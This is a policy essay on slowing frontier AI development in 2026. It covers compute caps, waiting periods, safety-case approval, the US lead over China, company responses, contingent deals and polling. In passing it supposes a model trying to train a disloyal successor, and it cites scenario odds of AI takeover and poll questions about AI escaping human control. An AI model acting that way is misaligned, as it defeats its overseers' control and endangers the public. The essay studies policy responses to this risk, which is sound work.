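A company could also try to get capability research done through its customers, for example by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models. According to the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the basic audit could not withstand determined cheating, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, one capped at 15% might actually use 21%.

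elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate the two policies as about equally good, with compute caps perhaps slightly better. (These are the forum names of Lifland and Dean.) A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when each new model speeds up research more. They would ideally use both, but if one proved much easier to enact, they would push for that one. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers restrictions on using new models inside the company.

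A compute cap also adds time mostly while models are less capable. Safety researchers might learn more from an extra month with very capable models than from one with today's. But a cap could start before anyone agreed that AI was speeding up its own development, and waiting for more capable models would be more dangerous.

The economist Li Gan questions whether safety research needs to take computing power from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a regulator who can divert some from customers instead. In the model, if the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 75%, diverting customers' compute to safety research, mostly at the start, reduces it to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. But Gan assumes that the regulator can delay each new capability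 only for a limited time, so his results do not show what a long halt would achieve. They do suggest that a company could gain more from extra safety research than from a short delay, if safety research is as effective as he assumes.

### Approval by safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If auditors found the safety case unconvincing, the company would have to stop developing the model until it had answered their concerns. Amodei's fifth principle could work this way, since he would block some models unless safety improved to match their capabilities.

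In August the AI Futures Project considered this kind of system the best in principle, because it would restrict progress only when progress was dangerous. A company that caught its model trying to train a disloyal successor would have to deal with that model, which a compute cap would not require. Companies would also have a reason to use safer but less efficient methods, such as making AI reason in steps that people can read.

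The project suggested that outside assessors estimate each company's monthly risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the government limit it to about 1%. In its example, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and the rule reduces this to about 40%. Three companies that each carry a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The project acknowledged that this risk is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours. The project accepted the higher risk because it thought the United States could not slow down enough to reduce it much further without losing its lead to China.

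By November, Westover was arguing on the same organisation's blog against relying on safety cases (*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, 2026). He wrote that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgment while companies pressed them to approve, so they might officially approve dangerous models. Officials could also favour one company over another, which is easier to hide in a complicated judgment than in a count of chips.

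Westover compares approval by safety case to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Thieves might also steal a company's methods before it built any model dangerous enough to fail a review. Companies would have an incentive to run fewer tests, because the tests could reveal a reason to stop.

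He also admits that a strict safety-case rule could stop development for too long, delaying AI's benefits and letting an adversary get ahead. For now he prefers simpler restrictions, such as a six-month waiting period or a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research. He would combine them with better security and an attempt to negotiate an international ban.

| Design | When it slows research most | What auditors check | Main difficulty |
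|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When each new model speeds up research a lot | Which models help with AI research | Deciding which models and tasks count |
| Compute cap | From the day it begins | How the company uses its chips | Separating safety from capability research |
| Safety case | When auditors reject the argument | Whether the model is safe enough | Agreeing on what counts as convincing |

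Opponents of a halt may find waiting periods and caps easier to accept because neither lets officials stop a company indefinitely. But a company could eventually build superintelligence while obeying either rule, so these limits are inadequate for those who want a halt.

### How long the United States could slow down

Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In August, the AI Futures Project put the lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers depend so much on American progress.

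On these estimates, even the longer delays that Lifland expects from a 60 to 90 day waiting period would be shorter than the lead. The one-year delay from a compute cap would use up nearly all of it. A plan that combined the two might need Chinese cooperation before it ended.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks that measuring the American lead in months understates the country's advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. It can also use more AI in its economy and armed forces. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its chips while American companies could not, or if export controls failed, which smuggling makes plausible.

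Security also affects how much the United States would lose by slowing down. If Chinese spies can steal an American model soon after a company trains it, moving faster gives the United States little lasting advantage. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. This gives Anthropic a good reason to put protections for its next model's weights in place before training it, even if the delay does little to slow AI in general. Amodei also supports three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to restrain China by other means.

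### Support, suspicion and what the companies did

The heads of Anthropic's main American rivals quickly endorsed the September essay. Berkowitz noted that Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, now wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

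Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warned that nobody yet knew what policies "pacing" would involve, so supporters could promise benefits that would never appear and opponents could attack policies that nobody had proposed. He liked the idea of adjusting the speed of AI to what institutions can handle, but thought it would be a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position. The companies' quick agreement in September is less impressive because each could have had a different policy in mind.

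David Sacks, who had dared the companies to slow down voluntarily, suspected *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Amodei's plan might protect the leading companies, depending on its details. A waiting period for the most capable models would hurt the leaders most, since companies behind them could keep using their newest models. But rich companies could more easily afford mandatory tests and evaluators, so a law that imposed these on small developers could justify Sacks's suspicion.

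Anthropic has since done part of what Sacks demanded. It began working with embedded evaluators, postponed a training run and adopted the 14-day trial without a law requiring it to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Its new shareholders expect growth, so a longer waiting period would test its sincerity more.

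Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, but they did not commit SpaceXAI or Google DeepMind to any particular step in the posts that Berkowitz quotes.

Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators also gained some official support. He wrote in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. Since the administration rejects international control of AI, this suggests that it may accept inspection inside American companies more easily than a global agreement. But advocating these steps does not oblige companies to take them, and Amodei still wants a law requiring them.

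People who want a longer slowdown or a halt gave the November essay a mixed reception. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and waiting periods but calls the overall plan "not far enough" because he would rather pause now. Mowshowitz objects to the belief that careful companies can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread as recruits tell competitors why they chose Anthropic instead, a process he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, and that spreading them does not justify racing to build superintelligence.

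Readers debated the training delay in the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026). Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. He argued that if Anthropic has an 80% chance of building superintelligence safely and a competitor has a 60% chance, leaving the work to the competitor makes the outcome worse. Competitors could make the same argument for continuing their own work.

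Another commenter wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend November and December on the later stages of their training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The embedded evaluators could also check by comparing Anthropic's earlier training schedule with how it used its chips during those six weeks.

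## When a conditional deal suits people who disagree about the danger

Advocates and opponents of a halt have argued for years about how dangerous AI is, and few on either side have changed their minds. Research on negotiation suggests they could make some kinds of deal without settling that argument.

### Betting on what will happen

People who disagree about the future can sign a *contingent contract*, in which some of what each must do depends on what happens. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended such contracts in their 1999 Harvard Business Review article *Betting on the Future*. They thought business partners often gave up deals that would have benefited both, because each was too sure of its own forecast or too suspicious of the other. With a contingent contract, the disagreement gives both parties a reason to sign, since each expects its own forecast to come true.

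Harvard's Program on Negotiation gives the example of a building contractor who offers a discount if the work is late. Suppose the contractor sees a 10% chance of finishing late and the customer sees a 70% chance. They agree to raise the price by $3,000 and to take off $10,000 if the work is late. The contractor expects the discount to cost $1,000 on average, for a net gain of $2,000. The customer expects to get back $7,000 on average, for a net gain of $4,000. If they had agreed about the chance of a delay, at most one of them could have expected to gain from these terms.

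The bet also tests honesty. A contractor who promises to finish on time but refuses any penalty for lateness may not believe the promise.

Many if-then commitments work in a similar way. A company head who sees a 5% chance that any model will reach a trigger in the next ten years expects to give up little by promising to stop there, while a halt advocate who puts the chance at 80% expects the same promise to matter a great deal. The company knows far more about its models than the advocate does, but the advocate doesn't have to rely on its assurances. A company that insists its models cannot break into well-defended networks can promise to stop if testers find that they can. A refusal would raise doubts, though an honest company might refuse because it distrusted the testers.

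A contingent contract needs an outcome that both parties can observe and neither can manipulate, and someone to enforce the terms. A building's completion date meets these requirements fairly well. AI triggers meet them less well because they depend on unreliable tests, and a company that runs its own tests can influence the results.

Enforcement would be hardest when the trigger fired, because the company might be richer and more important to its government than when it signed. One remedy is a bond. The company could deposit $10 billion with a neutral bank and forfeit it if it trained models after the trigger. But a company that expected to gain $50 billion by continuing to train would give up the deposit.

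A customer whose house is late gets a discount as compensation, but no contract could compensate halt advocates who turned out to be right about human extinction. A deal about AI therefore has to depend on a warning sign that comes before the catastrophe. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is may still disagree about whether such a sign will appear.

### A simple model of acceptance

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A halt advocate has to choose between a conditional deal and holding out for a full halt. Call the chance that the other parties adopt the deal and keep it *a*, the chance that its trigger fires in time *d*, and the chance of winning a full halt by holding out *s*. The advocate should prefer the deal if

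a × d > s

Suppose a = 0.5, d = 0.4 and s = 0.1. The deal has a 20% chance of stopping dangerous development in time, compared with 10% for holding out, so the advocate accepts. If the advocate has less faith in the trigger and sets d at 0.1, the deal's chance falls to 5% and the advocate refuses. With the same a and s, the advocate is indifferent when d is 0.2.

The chance that AI is dangerous does not appear in the formula, because it affects the value of both options equally. An advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should make the same choice as one who puts it at 95%, if they agree about a, d and s. Halt advocates who disagree about compromises may therefore differ mostly in their views on politics and testing. Someone who sees little hope of winning a full halt has more reason to accept a deal than someone who thinks the public will soon demand a full halt.

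AI researchers who fear the same danger can also disagree about how to respond to it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The two may disagree more about what a researcher can achieve inside the company than about the danger.

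The formula assigns the same value to every successful halt, so it overstates the value of narrow deals. An advocate who also fears unemployment or mass surveillance would gain less from a deal whose trigger concerned only biological weapons.

An opponent of a halt weighs different risks. A false alarm could stop useful work, but refusing every deal could lead to a harsher ban later, perhaps after an accident had frightened the public. Suppose the opponent sees a 20% chance of a false alarm under the deal, costing $100 billion, and a 5% chance of a later ban without it, costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $20 billion for the deal and $50 billion for the ban. The opponent should accept a deal that removes the risk of a ban, but refuse one that only reduces the risk from 5% to 4%, because the $10 billion saved would be less than the deal's expected cost.

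This opponent accepts the deal because it makes a full ban less likely. A halt advocate may refuse it for the same reason.

### Foothold or false reassurance

The advocate's formula treats s as fixed, and assumes that an advocate who takes the deal stops campaigning for a full halt. In practice the campaign could continue, and the deal might make it easier or harder to win. Call the chance of still winning a full halt in time, if the deal fails, *r*. An advocate who accepts the deal then has a total chance of

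a × d + (1 − a × d) × r

The table keeps a at 0.5. An advocate who holds out still has a 10% chance of success.

| Effect of the deal on the campaign | r | Total chance with a weak trigger (d = 0.1) | Total chance with a better trigger (d = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens it | 15% | 19.3% | 32% |
| No effect | 10% | 14.5% | 28% |
| Halves its chances | 5% | 9.8% | 24% |
| Ends it | 0% | 5% | 20% |

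If the deal did not affect the campaign, the advocate should accept even a weak trigger, because it would add a second way to succeed. Refusing makes sense only if the trigger is weak and the deal would cut the campaign's chances by roughly half or more.

According to the *foothold argument*, a modest deal makes a full halt easier to win. Even a narrow trigger requires testers, inspectors and officials with the legal power to stop a company, and a later government could use them for a wider halt. The deal would also establish that the public has the right to stop AI development. Governments protected the ozone layer in similar stages. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals destroying it, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those chemicals out completely. Stronger scientific evidence and affordable substitutes helped, but neither is guaranteed for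 AI.

The *false-reassurance argument* is that a weak deal makes people stop worrying. Politicians and companies can say they have dealt with the problem, while donors and volunteers turn to other causes. An off switch that nobody uses can have the same effect. Leahy and Alfour made a similar argument against responsible scaling policies in 2023.

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a discouraging precedent. It eliminated most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996.

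Opponents of a halt also have to ask whether a small deal would lead to stricter limits or satisfy the public, but they hope for the second outcome. If the deal leads to stricter limits, an opponent who accepts it may be helping to bring about the ban it was meant to prevent. Both sides can still sign if each expects the outcome it prefers. They would then be making a second bet, about politics, and no contract would compensate the loser.

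### What voters choose

Polls give some idea of how much support a full halt has and whether a milder offer would reduce that support. They consistently find that Americans want AI to slow down. In a September poll for the Associated Press, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

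In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, more than half of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Just before the November elections, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

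Even so, polls find large majorities in favour of a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 supported a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, while 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and did not mention lost benefits or competition from China, so the survey probably found more support than a real campaign would.

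The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 adults in October 2025, the month of its Statement on Superintelligence. In the survey, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, but 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, which is a different policy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both. Many people may have chosen either answer simply because they wanted more caution.

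Data for Progress, a polling firm, surveyed over 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders bill in September 2026. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence, and 25% were opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Because the question combined the two policies, the result does not measure support for either one alone.

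These polls asked people about a halt by itself, but a legislature usually has alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) comes closer to the choice a legislature faces. In June, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between three policies, presented in pairs. The first was a conditional ban, under which building AI more powerful than existing systems "would be made illegal for the time being". Developers could build more powerful systems only after further research had proved them safe. The second was "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to take safety and security measures, including measures to stop AI from helping to build biological weapons or escaping human control. The third was no regulation of AI developers, with users alone responsible for illegal activity.

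| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July to August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans, until stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proved safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Conditional ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
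| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Conditional ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

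The ban lost two thirds of its support when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. At least 42% of the voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban mainly as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated. Its questions about local data centres had a similar result. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI, 57% wanted a ban, but only 38% did when the alternative came with guardrails.

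This is the best available evidence for false reassurance, but it is indirect. The voters compared two policies on a single day. Nobody asked them whether they would stop supporting a ban once Congress passed guardrails, or what they would want if the guardrails failed. An advocate could reply that many who preferred guardrails believed they would work, and might change their minds after another incident like OpenAI's break-in.

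In the same figures, voters preferred a ban to no regulation by more than three to one, so opponents of a halt may make a ban more likely by blocking every moderate rule. In the model, that makes refusing a deal worse for them. But voters seldom choose directly, and the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass the present Congress regardless of the polls.

The finding that 82% of people want companies to show that they can control superhuman AI before building it seems to contradict the finding that 21% chose a ban over guardrails. Part of the explanation is that the ban would have applied to anything more powerful than the models of June 2026, while the other rule would have let companies keep improving their models until they approached AI smarter than humans. The questions also differed in format, because the pollsters asked people only to agree or disagree with a reassuring statement about control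 and offered no competing policy. They asked the same way about a guaranteed "off switch", which 86% wanted. The survey did not define that phrase, so some people may have pictured a button on one machine, which is far less than MIRI proposes.

None of these questions described a trigger. The pauses and bans would all start immediately. Most would end once someone had shown that AI was safe or had written rules for it, while the ban on superintelligence in the Data for Progress question would be permanent. A pollster could instead ask whether companies should be free to continue until a model fails an agreed test, and then have to stop. Voters who reject a ban might accept that, but so might people who would otherwise support one.

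### Whether people with absolute positions can bargain

In the acceptance model, people are assumed to compare their chances and choose the better option. Some positions that sound absolute still fit the model. For example, a halt advocate who believes no trigger could fire in time sets d at zero and refuses every deal that relies on a trigger, but a convincing test could change that estimate.

In September 2026, William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement who ran for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause. According to Common Dreams, Lawrence considered even a 5% chance of disasters such as the release of a biological weapon too great, but also thought AI could bring tremendous benefits. Someone who reasons this way might accept a deal that reduced the risk far enough.

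Other people will not compromise, whatever they are offered. Members of Stop AI think nobody should ever build AGI, and some opponents of a halt would reject international control of AI however well it was designed. Psychologists call such a commitment a *sacred value*, even when it isn't religious. Someone who holds one may be insulted by an offer of money to give it up.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested how such people respond to offers in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person considered a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return to their former homes. Some read only about the concession, some read that their side would also receive a material benefit, such as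 money, and some read that the other side would give up something it held sacred.

Nearly half the settlers thought it was never permissible to give up any of the land, whatever the benefit. In all three samples, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal among people with absolute views like this. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced that opposition, even though it brought them no money. People willing to bargain over the issue did not react to the material offer with the same hostility.

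Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, including Ginges and Atran, reported a similar effect in Iran in 2010. A fairly small minority of Iranians treated the country's nuclear energy programme as sacred, and economic offers and threats made them angrier and more opposed to a deal. The researchers did not find this pattern for nuclear weapons, so people can hold one part of a dispute sacred and bargain over another. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that support for violence depended more on a sense of justice and meaning than on practical benefits. Its researchers cautioned that the result might not hold in other conflicts.

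These refusals may be less firm than they seem. The peace deals were hypothetical, so people could express outrage without giving up a real chance of peace. People may also call a principle absolute without having considered every case. In experiments published in 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often relaxed supposedly absolute values when asked to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely.

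None of these experiments involved a dispute about AI, so they apply to it only by analogy. The Israelis and Palestinians were living through a violent conflict over land and homes. The dispute over a halt is largely about a forecast, so people could change their position in response to new evidence without betraying their principles.

If the analogy holds, some obvious offers could backfire. A halt advocate who believes that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives might be insulted by a promise of generous dividends or a large grant for safety research. An opponent who defends scientific freedom on principle might also be insulted by compensation for lost profits. A company head could instead openly admit that it was wrong to take such risks without asking the public, and halt advocates could acknowledge that some people would die waiting for medicines delayed by a halt. Each side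 would be conceding something it usually avoids saying, but halt advocates might dismiss an admission from a company that kept training models at full speed.

The people who negotiate a deal also have to answer to others. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are less likely to construct a contingent agreement when their concern for the relationship and their accountability are out of balance. The head of a protest group may have no relationship with an AI company to protect, but has supporters who joined to demand a halt. Those supporters could abandon a leader who accepted a trigger, even if the expected benefits of the deal outweighed the risks. A company head who accepted the same trigger would have to explain it to shareholders.
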